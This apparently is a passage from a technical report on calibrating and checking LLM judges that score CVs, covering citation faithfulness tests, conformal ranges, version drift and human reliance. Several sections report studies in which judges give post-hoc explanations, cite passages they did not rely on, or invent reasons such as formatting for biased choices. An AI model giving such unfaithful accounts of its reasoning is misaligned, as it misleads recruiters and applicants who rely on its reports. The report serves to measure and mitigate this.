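| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The researchers summarise the untrained model's result as about one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. That matches the rates on NQ and HAGRID, but the rate across all three Wikipedia sets is 12.9%, closer to one in eight. Rewarding correct answers brought no detectable improvement, which is unsurprising because the rewards did not depend on which passage the model cited. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search was 3 points worse than the original model. The study could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more, and it gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search.

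Khan and Bhuyan also point out another reading of their results. The altered passage does contain the words of the claim, so a model that cites it may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages. The test shows that citations can depend on wording, but it doesn't show where the answer came from.

Evidence from inside a model supports this. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B the same question with a relevant document and with an unrelated one, then copied internal activations from one run into the other to see which ones changed the decision to cite. The decision depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal state at the answer word was not among the strongest influences. So the model may choose a citation in parallel with producing the answer, at least for short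 factual questions in this small model.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether a model's answer came from the passages or from memory. They changed a fact, typically a date, everywhere it appeared in the passages and asked the question again. A model that still gave the original fact had relied on memory. Across six small open-weight models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test came from memory. The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of the claims from memory, about as often as to claims taken from the passages.

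None of these rates applies directly to CVs, because a judge can't have memorised the career of an unknown applicant. But it can still base its score on something other than the quote, such as a job title, a famous employer or polished prose.

### Judges that explain a verdict after reaching it

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether irrelevant information affects a judge's verdict and explanation. The judges were five open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters, and each made 1,000 comparisons between pairs of summaries. In most of the experiments, one model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

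The researchers changed only the labels on the summaries. Without labels, the judges chose the first summary 46% to 55% of the time. When the researchers labelled it as the work of a language model and the other as the output of older software, its share rose to between 75% and 100%, reaching 100% for three of the five judges. Placebo labels, which were meant to look credible but carry no information, raised the first summary's share from 55% to 100% for Mistral-7B and lowered it from 46% to 23% for Qwen2.5-7B.

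The explanations could change even when the verdict didn't. In those cases, about 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations used language closer to the description of the favoured label, compared with 10% or less for three of the other judges. The study also reports that explanations shifted by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. By its formula, a shift that large would make the two explanations nearly opposite in meaning, which is hard to believe when both support the same verdict.

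In another test, the judges gave verdicts after seeing misleading labels, then changed 76% to 85% of them when shown the correct labels. They changed 5% to 22% when they first had to quote evidence for each criterion and then score using only those locked notes. This supports the earlier advice to ask for quotes before scores.

The size of the benefit is less certain. Judges using locked notes declared ties in 82% to 94% of the unlabelled pairs, which was usually right here but could be a weakness when candidates really differ. The paper reports no confidence intervals, and its main text and appendix give conflicting accounts of what the misleading labels did.

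In CV screening, the irrelevant label might be a note that a director referred the applicant. A judge could raise the score because of the note and then support the higher score with genuine quotes about contracts. The simplest protection is to keep such notes out of the prompt.

### Removing the quote and scoring again

If a quote caused a score, removing it should change the score. This follows from Wallat and colleagues' condition for faithful citations, that altering the relevant information should change the statement or how the model arrives at it.

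A developer can score the CV several times without the quoted line, then several times without a different line of similar length. The second set is a control for the effect of shortening the CV. The quote's effect is the difference between the two averages:

$$D = \bar{x}_{\text{other line removed}} - \bar{x}_{\text{quote removed}}$$

Suppose the judge's average score for contract drafting is 3.9 with "Advised tenants on rent arrears" removed and 1.5 with the line about supplier contracts removed, so $D$ is 2.4. With ten runs of each version and a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs, the standard error of $D$ is $0.5\sqrt{2/10}$, or 0.22, so the quote clearly mattered. If the second average had been 3.8, $D$ would be only 0.1, too small to distinguish from the variation between runs.

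A small $D$ doesn't prove that the judge ignored the quote, because the CV may mention contracts in two lines, either of which is enough for 4 points. To check, the developer should remove every line about contracts at once. If the score stays high, the judge is giving points for something else.

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran a stronger version of this test. For each of 493 criteria for medical answers, a model wrote one response meant to meet the criterion and another meant to violate it. Qwen2.5-7B, acting as judge, gave the expected opposite verdicts in only 37.7% of the pairs. The small model that wrote the responses may have caused some of the failures, and a current judge would probably do better. Still, a judge could quote accurately from two responses with opposite evidence and give both the same verdict.

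Removal tests have limits even when the developer can see the model's probabilities. Abbas and colleagues measured how much less likely an answer became when they removed a passage. This measure only weakly distinguished claims based on the passages from claims based on the model's memory, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. Memory is less of a problem with CVs, but a CV can repeat the same evidence elsewhere, so removing one passage may not change the score.

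Changing a fact instead of deleting it also needs care. When the researchers forgot to change the passages' titles, the measured rate of reliance on memory roughly doubled. Qwen2.5-7B also kept the original date more often when the change was larger, in 4.6% of cases when the new date was two to five years away and 16.3% when it was more than a century away. An edited CV should therefore be plausible and consistent throughout.

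Ten runs of each version add 20 runs per criterion, so it makes sense to test only a sample of CVs, or only the criteria that decide whether an applicant reaches the cutoff. Even a large $D$ shows only that the quote affected the score, not that the line deserves 4 points rather than 2.

### Quoting one side of the evidence

The line about outside solicitors would change how a recruiter reads the claim about drafting contracts. But the quote would still pass both checks, and removing it would still lower the score. The evidence signal from the previous section wouldn't fall, because it only counts support for the points awarded.

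Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, measured how often fact-checking models give a one-sided verdict when the evidence conflicts. Four models received claims with evidence attached and could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. On 150 claims that the dataset marks as having conflicting evidence, the models gave a one-sided verdict 59% to 64% of the time with a neutral prompt. When the prompt told them not to do this and included three worked examples, they still did so 21% to 48% of the time.

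The models could often recognise the conflict. In a new conversation, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 could quote evidence for both sides on about two thirds of the claims where they had given a one-sided verdict. Stated confidence gave little warning of one-sided verdicts. In an older panel of three models, it averaged 0.90 for such verdicts and 0.93 for correct ones.

The obvious remedy is to ask for evidence against each criterion as well as for it. Xu had each model list both kinds of evidence before giving its verdict:

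| Judge | One-sided verdicts on conflicting evidence, before → after | One-sided evidence wrongly called conflicting, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% → 18% | 9% → 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% → 22% | 5% → 8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% → 39% | 4% → 4% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 22% → 25% | 18% → 13% |

Three of the four models improved, but GPT-5.6 Terra did so partly by reporting more conflict everywhere. In CV scoring, that would mean doubting some applicants without reason. The rates also depend on the dataset's labels, which are open to dispute. When two reviewers checked 20 of the claims, one found truly conflicting evidence for three and the other for two, with no claims in common.

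Asking the judge for quotations on both sides still helps, because a recruiter can then see the contrary line even if the judge gives it too little weight. The judge should also compare claims with dates, since a CV that claims five years of management may list only two years in a management job. But applicants choose what goes into their CVs, and most of the evidence against them will be somewhere else.

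### Accurate quotes of false claims

The verbatim check confirms only that the applicant made the claim. The claim may still be false, and a detailed false claim can look like better evidence than a vague true one.

In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o science questions with evidence that contained the right answer but varied in apparent strength, such as a reputable source or an anonymous post, and a controlled experiment or a casual observation. Stronger evidence significantly raised both the confidence the models stated (p = 0.015) and the confidence measured by repeated sampling (p = 0.038). It did not always raise accuracy. When the models stated their confidence, they were more accurate with the less reputable sources and with the less detailed evidence.

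False evidence made GPT-3.5 Turbo more confident and less accurate on school mathematics problems. Its average stated confidence rose from 0.74 without evidence to 0.93 with false evidence, while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. This was the most extreme result. GPT-4o's confidence on the same kind of problem fell slightly, from 0.92 to 0.88, although it got only 16.5% right. Both models are old, so these figures may not describe current judges. But a newer model that reads only the CV still cannot tell whether the applicant drafted those contracts.

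Confirming that a quoted claim is true requires a source outside the CV. An employer can confirm a degree with the university, ask a former manager about the contract work, or have the applicant mark up a sample contract. Checking every claim for every applicant would cost too much, so employers could start with the claims that decide who is shortlisted. If they check only after shortlisting, an honest applicant may already have lost a place to someone who invented experience. Until a claim is checked, the screen can label the quote "stated by the applicant", which is more accurate than "verified".

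### When there is nothing to quote

A score of 0 for managing staff could mean that the CV shows the applicant has never managed anyone, that it doesn't mention management, or that the judge missed the relevant line. Only the first case can be supported by a quotation. The system should record the three cases separately, because a recruiter would respond to each differently.

Models don't reliably distinguish missing evidence from negative evidence. Xu also tested 35 claims whose evidence was marked as insufficient, and the four models still gave a verdict for or against the claim in 9% to 29% of cases. On a second dataset, with 50 such claims, the rates were 38% to 48%.

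Before reporting that something is absent, the system should search the whole CV, including for other wording such as "supervised" or "line manager". It can also show the recruiter the closest lines it found. How far to trust the result depends on how often searches miss things and how common the experience is. If a share $\pi$ of CVs mention it, and the search misses a share $m$ of those mentions, then the probability that a CV mentions it although the search found nothing is

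$$P(\text{mentioned} \mid \text{not found}) = \frac{\pi m}{\pi m + (1-\pi)}$$

Suppose the search misses 10% of mentions and never finds one that isn't there. If 20% of applicants mention managing staff, only about 2% of the "not found" results are wrong. If 80% mention a law degree, 29% are wrong. So the system should double-check "not found" results most carefully for qualifications that nearly everyone has.

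Even a perfect search only finds what is in the CV. The applicant may have managed people and left it out because the advertisement didn't mention it. The employer can ask about an essential requirement directly on the application form.

### Checkable and probable

A verified quote makes a score more likely to be right only if quotes pass more often for right scores than for wrong ones. In terms of odds,

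$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

Suppose 70% of a judge's scores are right. If its quotes pass a verbatim check for 75% of the right scores and 50% of the wrong ones, a pass raises the probability that a score is right to 78%. If the judge copies almost perfectly, its quotes might pass for 99% of the right scores and 98% of the wrong ones, and a pass leaves the probability at 70%. The check therefore can't separate right scores from wrong ones for a model like Claude Opus 5, whose quotes from the clinical guidelines all passed after normalising.

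The quote still lets a recruiter check the score by finding the line about supplier contracts, reading what surrounds it, and deciding whether it deserves 4 points. But the quote doesn't show how likely the 4 is to be right. The developer can estimate that only by comparing scores with reference ratings.

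## How are these signals turned into a calibrated label?

To turn a signal into a probability, the developer has to check it against reference ratings and measure how often scores with that signal are right. Without this check, a sampling agreement of 0.8 doesn't mean that a score has an 80% chance of being right, because a judge can repeat a wrong score as consistently as a right one. The same is true of an evidence signal.

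### Fitting the signals to expert ratings

The developer first has to define "right". Here, an AI score out of 10 is right if it falls within one point of the average score from several experts. The work then has four steps:

1. Experts score a random sample of CVs from the kind of applicants the system will screen, without seeing the AI scores.
2. The developer fits a model that predicts from the signals whether each AI score is right.
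3. The developer chooses the cutoffs between "high", "medium" and "low".
4. The developer counts how often each label is right on fresh CVs that played no part in steps 2 and 3.

The usual model for step 2 is a logistic regression. With agreement $A$ and the evidence signal $E$ as inputs, the estimated probability that a score is right is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1A+b_2E)}}$$

With a single input, this is Platt scaling, a method first used for an older type of classifier. Software finds the coefficients that make the observed outcomes most probable, which means minimising

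$$-\sum_i \bigl[y_i\ln \hat p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-\hat p_i)\bigr]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a right score and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose the fit gives $b_0=-3$, $b_1=3$ and $b_2=2$. An agreement of 0.8 then corresponds to an 80% chance of being right if checked passages support every point. The chance falls to 63% if the evidence signal is 0.56, as it was for the legal officer's CV, and to 35% if the evidence signal is zero. A coefficient near zero would mean its signal adds almost nothing to the other. That could easily happen with the verbatim check if the judge copies perfectly.

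The developer can add inputs, such as the score's distance from the cutoff if the label concerns passing that cutoff. More inputs make it easier for the model to overfit, meaning it fits noise in the sample, so Qi and colleagues penalise large coefficients in VERDI's seven-input model. More flexible curves also make overfitting easier. Isotonic regression can fit any rising step pattern, and *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that it overfits when the input takes only a few distinct values, as agreement over ten runs does. Platt scaling was the most robust default in that comparison.

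### What 500 rated cases can support

Suppose the developer fixes the cutoffs, then tests the labels on 500 new CVs. The last column gives the Wilson interval for each share.

| Label | CVs | Right | Share right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 300 | 246 | 82% | 77% to 86% |
| Medium | 140 | 91 | 65% | 57% to 72% |
| Low | 60 | 24 | 40% | 29% to 53% |

Beside "high", the system can truthfully print "In testing, about 8 in 10 scores with this label were within one point of the experts' average." For "medium", the figure is about 2 in 3. For "low", it is about 4 in 10, but that comes from only 60 CVs, so the true share could be anywhere from 3 in 10 to just over half. The developer therefore can't claim that a score labelled "low" is more likely wrong than right.

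A score labelled "high" can also be wrong. The "high" group contains 54 of the 139 wrong scores, more than the 36 in the "low" group, because it is five times as large. A recruiter who double-checks only the "low" scores would miss 103 errors. Even a score counted as right can be a point off, so a 6.4 labelled "high" may belong to an applicant whom the experts would score below a cutoff of 6.

Halving the width of the "low" interval would take about 240 CVs with that label. Only 12% of applicants get it, so experts would have to rate about 2,000 randomly chosen CVs to find that many. They would have fewer to rate if the developer ran the system on a large batch and sent them a random sample of the "low" cases. This would still give an unbiased estimate of how often "low" scores are right, but the developer would have to reweight the label groups to estimate overall accuracy.

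### A range around the score

Instead of a word, the system can show a range that should contain the experts' rating. Conformal prediction builds such ranges from past errors without assuming that they follow a normal curve. In its simplest form, the developer takes $n$ CVs with reference ratings, calculates the absolute error of each AI score, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For a coverage of $1-\alpha$, the margin is the error in position

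$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 CVs and 90% coverage, $k$ is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 1.4, a score of 6.1 becomes a range of 4.7 to 7.5.

This works because the error for a new CV from the same pool is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when ranked with the other 99, so it has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90. The method requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A batch of applicants for a different job may well break that condition. The 90% is an average over possible calibration samples. With 99 CVs, the coverage a developer actually gets has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

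The simple version gives every CV the same margin. In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested nine methods that can give wider ranges to harder cases, based on the probability the judge assigns to each rating from 1 to 5. They used half of each dataset for calibration and half for testing, and averaged the results over 30 random splits. The table shows results for GPT-4o mini with the method that best balanced width and coverage. A range can be at most 4 points wide.

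| What the judge rates | Average width | Coverage (target 90%) | Coverage after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: consistency with the source | 0.69 | 91% | 92% |
| Summaries: fluency | 0.92 | 89% | 91% |
| Summaries: relevance | 1.97 | 90% | 93% |
| Summaries: coherence | 2.62 | 90% | 93% |
| Reasoning about everyday situations | 2.96 | 86% | 89% |
| Reasoning in school mathematics | 2.15 | 85% | 87% |

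The adjustment moves the ends of a range to ratings that people can give, so 2.2 to 3.9 becomes 2 to 4. This captures many ratings that the original range narrowly missed. The reasoning sets had only about 200 cases each, and the researchers attribute the low coverage on these sets to too little calibration data. But the basic guarantee holds at any sample size, so the way these more elaborate methods were fitted probably also contributed.

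A range can have the promised coverage and still be too wide to be useful. A width of 2.62 spans about two thirds of the scale, so it would rarely help a recruiter decide. The midpoints of the ranges were more helpful. For fluency, they were off by 0.49 points on average, compared with 1.98 for the judge's raw scores. Most of that gain probably comes from removing a consistent bias, since the rank correlation with human ratings rose only from 0.22 to 0.33.

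The guarantee is also an average over all applicants, so it may not hold for a particular group. Suppose the ranges contain the experts' rating 95% of the time for the 80% of applicants with conventional CVs, but only 70% of the time for the other 20%. Overall coverage is still 90%, and that figure alone doesn't show the difference. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) explains that an exact guarantee for each case is impossible with a finite sample unless the developer makes strong assumptions.

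A developer can instead calibrate each known group separately, as *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) does. Career changers, for instance, would get a margin based on the errors for other career changers. At 90% coverage, a group needs at least nine rated cases to get a finite margin, and with exactly nine, the margin is the largest error. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average across the group.

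### Correcting an average

Sometimes an employer wants a figure for the whole pool, such as the share of applicants who meet a requirement. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct such a figure for the judge's errors. Let $\hat p$ be the share that the judge passes, $q_1$ the share of truly qualified applicants it passes, and $q_0$ the share of truly unqualified applicants it fails. The corrected share is

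$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Suppose the judge passes 48% of 1,000 applicants, and a check on 100 qualified and 100 unqualified applicants gives $q_1=0.9$ and $q_0=0.7$. The corrected share is 0.18/0.6, or 30%. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would be 48% plus or minus 3 points, which excludes the better estimate entirely. The corrected interval has to include the uncertainty in $q_0$ and $q_1$:

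$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+(1-\hat\theta)^2\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\hat\theta^2\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of applicants, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of unqualified and qualified people in the check. The result is 30% plus or minus 12 points. About three quarters of the variance comes from the term for $q_0$, so the employer would gain most by checking more unqualified applicants. The correction still works when the share of qualified applicants changes, if the judge's two error rates stay the same. It doesn't show which of the 480 passes were wrong.

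### Other signals to calibrate

A label can also use inputs other than agreement and quotations. The one that takes the least compute is the judge's own statement of how confident it is. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared this stated confidence with two other signals when seven open-weight models graded science answers against yes-or-no rubric items. The ranges in the table cover three datasets, and the last two columns are averages for the four larger models.

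| Signal | ECE, all models | AUROC | Share of grades acceptable at 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.166 | 0.61–0.64 | 4–31% |
| Agreement over five runs | 0.229 | 0.54–0.56 | 0–1% |
| Token probability | 0.235 | 0.62–0.66 | 0–20% |

The researchers recommend stated confidence because it has the lowest calibration error. But a developer with rated cases can correct any signal's calibration, so discrimination, or how well a signal separates right from wrong grades, matters more, and token probability discriminates about as well as stated confidence. Agreement did worst, partly because all five runs matched 89.5% of the time and no threshold can separate right from wrong grades within that unanimous group. With any of these signals, the larger models could have graded less than a third of the answers automatically at a 10% error rate.

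Other comparisons rank the signals differently. On 50 graduate-level science questions, Ding found that agreement had a slightly higher rank correlation with correctness (0.31) than stated confidence (0.21), but stated confidence was better for choosing which answers to accept. With so few questions, chance could explain either result. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which signal looks better can change with the method of measurement, even for the same answers. Developers should therefore test the signals on their own rated cases.

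Token probabilities often cluster near certainty. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), judges compared 490 pairs of answers. One group of answers had an average token probability of 98% of being the better of the pair, but only 61% of them were. In the group with the highest probabilities that the judges stated, the average was 88%, and 76% of the answers were better.

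In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) found that a saturated probability from a judge of image tasks can still contain useful information. Gemini 2.5 Flash put more than 99% probability on one rating in 83% of cases, but matched the human rating in only 32%. Its conformal ranges were still the narrowest of the three judges tested, because the small probabilities it gave the other ratings helped to predict its errors.

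*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how far confidence exceeds accuracy on JudgeBench, a set of 350 answer pairs in which one answer is correct and the other subtly wrong. Of 14 models, Qwen3-235B was the most accurate at 77%, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.12. GPT-4o was right 50% of the time. Repeating the question didn't correct its overconfidence, as its ECE was 0.39 for stated confidence, 0.47 for agreement over ten runs and 0.45 for token probability. The weakest model, Mistral-Nemo, had an accuracy of 20% and an ECE of 0.74. Its result is hard to interpret because guessing should get about 50%, so the test probably counts other things as errors besides choosing the wrong answer. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the pairs are deliberately difficult.

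A developer who can read a model's internal activations can estimate confidence from them with a small classifier called a probe. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of a judge's output, using the Brier score as the loss. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for Llama 70B.

| Test material | Stated confidence | Agreement over ten runs | Probe |
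|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, same source as training | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| Human preferences, same source as training | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |

The probe takes about a tenth as much computation as ten runs. It was too cautious on RewardBench, where the judges were usually right. The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the other signals were not calibrated. Fitting a logistic curve to stated confidence on the same examples might remove much of the probe's advantage. A company that uses its judge through a provider's interface usually can't see the activations the probe needs.

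Wagner, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Black-box Uncertainty Quantification Method for LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a more elaborate use of token probabilities. The judge writes an argument for every possible rating, and the system measures how probable each rating is after each argument. If one rating stays probable after every argument, the system labels it "low uncertainty". Ratings with this label matched human ratings more often, but on a five-level rubric the method takes 5 calls for the arguments and 25 for the probabilities.

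### Passing doubtful cases to people

A calibrated probability lets the employer decide which scores to accept automatically. If accepting a right score gains one unit and accepting a wrong one costs $\lambda$ units, while passing the case on gains and costs nothing, accepting pays when

$$\hat p\ge\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

If a wrong score does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 80%. The "high" group in the 500-case example is just above that at 82%, but its interval extends down to 77%.

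Ordinary code should apply this rule, because models don't apply it well. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models the penalty for a wrong answer and let them abstain. The models almost never abstained, even at penalties of up to 100 points, and their stated confidence barely changed. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 mini's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, was −0.54. Applying the rule to its stated confidence raised this to −0.09, still slightly worse than abstaining every time.

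An employer may also want to limit the error rate among accepted scores. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) explains a method for doing this by Jung and colleagues. The developer starts at the highest confidence threshold, counts the errors among rated cases above it, and calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. The developer then lowers the threshold step by step until the bound exceeds the limit, and uses the last threshold that met the limit as the cutoff.

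Suppose the target is an error rate of at most 10%, with 95% certainty. If 4 of the 100 most confident scores are wrong, the upper bound on the true error rate is about 9%, so the employer can accept scores that are at least that confident. With 5 wrong, the bound is just over 10% and the threshold fails, although the observed error rate is 5%. The full "high" group, with 54 errors in 300, has a bound of about 22%.

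The method depends on errors becoming rarer as confidence rises. Jin and colleagues show that with GPT-4 as judge, agreement with people doesn't always rise with confidence. They train a separate model to rank cases by how likely the judge is to agree with people, and using this ranking met the target more often in their tests.

A doubtful case can be retried before it goes to a person. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), when a judge of factual answers is uncertain, it searches the web for evidence and tries again. It flags the case for human review only if it is still uncertain.

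### When the calibration stops holding

A new model version can invalidate the labels. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), two versions of Claude Opus reviewed the same research papers. Even when the prompt stated that about 30% of submissions are accepted, version 4.6 accepted 92% and version 5.5 accepted 12%.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, explain why one correction can't repair every change. They had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals, and distinguish three kinds of change:

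- The scores all move up or down. Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Recalibration can correct this.
- The order of the proposals changes. No relabelling of the old scores can recover the new order, so the developer has to score everything again.
- The scores stop distinguishing between proposals. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of them the same score, and 59% of the top 30% changed. The developer shouldn't use such a version.

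Mistral's output still included specific reasons for each proposal. If a judge gives nearly every proposal the same score, its repeated scores will also agree almost perfectly. A label fitted to the old version could therefore show "high" beside almost every score.

Zhang and Yang propose auditing a new model version before switching to it, using about 200 calls on a fixed set of proposals. Sunkavalli found that rescoring 20 fixed essays was enough to detect four of five version changes, while detecting the smallest change took about 100 essays. After a version change, the developer can rescore the original 500 CVs with the new version and refit the labels. The experts don't need to rate the CVs again, because their ratings don't depend on the model.

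The fixed set also helps explain a sudden fall in average scores, which could come from weaker applicants or a harsher judge. *Who Drifted* (2026) mixes items with frozen human ratings into the normal flow of work. The items and their ratings never change, so if the judge's scores for them move, the judge must have changed.

A new job causes a different problem, because its criteria may be harder for the judge to assess. For one judge, Kumar and colleagues' conformal ranges averaged 2.08 points wide for questions about the aesthetics of images and 3.50 for questions about infographics, out of a possible 4. Labels calibrated on legal officers may therefore be badly wrong for technologists, and the employer needs a new rated sample to check.

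Small groups within one job are hard to check. If the 500 CVs include 25 career changers with the label "high" and 18 of their scores are right, that is 72%, with an interval from 52% to 86%. The label could be as accurate for them as for everyone else, or their scores could be right only slightly more than half the time.

Weaknesses in the reference ratings also carry over into the calibration. Kumar and colleagues found ranges 4.5 times narrower on image captions rated by several people than on a mixed set of tasks with one rater each, though the captions were also a simpler task. But *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that when raters disagree among themselves, comparing a judge with their pooled label often makes the judge appear to match or surpass people. The developer should therefore report how often one expert's score falls within a point of the other experts' average.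 If that happens only 75% of the time, the developer may need to improve the rubric before the judge.

### Outcomes that employers never see

An employer that wants its label to predict job performance has no performance data for the people it rejected. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) calls this the "selective labels" problem: if an algorithm picks someone the firm never interviewed, nobody can see how the interview would have gone.

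A score's accuracy among hires can be very different from its accuracy among all applicants. Suppose an employer hires 50 of 1,000 applicants and 40 of them perform about as well as their scores predicted. The score was right for 80% of the hires, but for all 1,000 applicants the share could be anywhere from 4% (if it was wrong for everyone rejected) to 99% (if it was right for all of them). The employer could narrow this range by interviewing a few randomly chosen applicants with low scores, although interviews don't directly measure job performance.

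The missing outcomes are also spread unevenly across groups. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) considers a manager who sets a higher bar for African American applicants. The firm hires fewer of them, so it has less data on how accurate the scores are for them. Those it does hire have cleared the higher bar, so they may perform better than their scores predict, and a model trained on them can overestimate the rest of the group.

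Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) offer a partial substitute in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, using pairs of CVs built so that one candidate is better. They collected 186 job descriptions and had language models split each one into required and preferred qualifications. A model then wrote a CV that met exactly the requirements. It made weaker versions by removing one, two or three required qualifications, and stronger versions by adding the same number of preferred ones. The researchers checked 54 of these unequal pairs and 26 pairs of reworded but equally qualified CVs by hand, and removed four pairs with minor errors.

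The judge had to choose the better candidate or abstain. The table shows how often it chose correctly. Where there are two figures, they are for CVs written by Claude Sonnet 4 and by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Judge | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87%, 93% | 97%, 99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83%, 90% | 93%, 98% | 98%, 99% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50%, 59% | 74%, 90% | 86%, 97% |
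| Llama 3.3 70B | 44%, 50% | 66%, 77% | 76%, 88% |

For the median model, 93% of errors were abstentions and 7% were choices of the weaker candidate. On equally qualified pairs, where abstaining was correct, most models still picked a candidate more than 10% of the time when the CVs contained signs of race or gender. Some gave invented reasons for their choice, such as better formatting when the formatting was similar.

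A developer can use such pairs to test a confidence label without any human ratings. The system scores both CVs separately, and the developer checks whether the stronger one gets the higher score and whether the confidence labels are lower when it doesn't. Pairs that differ by one qualification are the most useful, because the judges make enough errors on them to test the label.

The results are probably optimistic for real applicants. When the researchers used anonymised CVs from an online forum, the share of correct choices fell by 9 percentage points on average. Real candidates also rarely differ by a neat subset of qualifications, since one may have more experience and the other a better degree. And the pairs test only the order of two scores, so a judge that gave every candidate two points too many could still pass.

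## Do people follow confidence labels, and can they tell when the labels are wrong?

A calibrated label improves a hiring decision only if the recruiter acts on it in the right cases. Experiments test this by measuring three outcomes that are easy to confuse.

Trust is an attitude, which researchers measure with questionnaires. Agreement is a behaviour, measured by how often the person's final answer matches the AI's. Accuracy is how often that final answer is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and explain why a rise in one of these may not bring a rise in the others. A recruiter with 400 CVs to read may follow a tool they distrust because they have little time to check it. If they like the tool, they may make more mistakes by accepting its wrong answers.

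People can also become more confident without becoming more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 49.8% of the answers right after seeing the AI's prediction, although the researchers had told them the AI was right about 76% of the time. Adding explanations made participants more confident, but their accuracy was 48.8%.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

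In the usual experiment, the participant answers alone, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the two simplest measures of reliance. The agreement fraction is the share of all final answers that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that such measures show how much people relied on the AI, but not whether they should have.

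Researchers find that out by sorting the disagreements by whether the advice was right. Suppose recruiters A and B each disagree with the AI on 100 CVs about whether the applicant meets a requirement. For each recruiter, the AI is right about 60 CVs and the recruiter is right about the other 40.

| | Accepts the AI's answer | Keeps own answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (60 CVs) | Appropriate: A 45, B 30 | Underreliance: A 15, B 30 |
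| AI wrong (40 CVs) | Overreliance: A 10, B 25 | Appropriate: A 30, B 15 |

Both recruiters switch on 55 of the 100 CVs, so they have the same switch fraction. But A ends up right on 75 CVs and B on only 45, fewer than if B had accepted every AI suggestion.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) turns the four outcomes into two rates, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{\text{right advice accepted}}{\text{all right advice}} \qquad \text{RSR}=\frac{\text{wrong advice rejected}}{\text{all wrong advice}}$$

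Both rates count only cases where the person and the AI first disagreed and one of them was right. Recruiter A scores 0.75 on both, while Recruiter B scores 0.50 on the first and 0.375 on the second. A label can raise both rates if it helps people tell right advice from wrong, but one that makes them warier of all AI advice raises the second rate and lowers the first.

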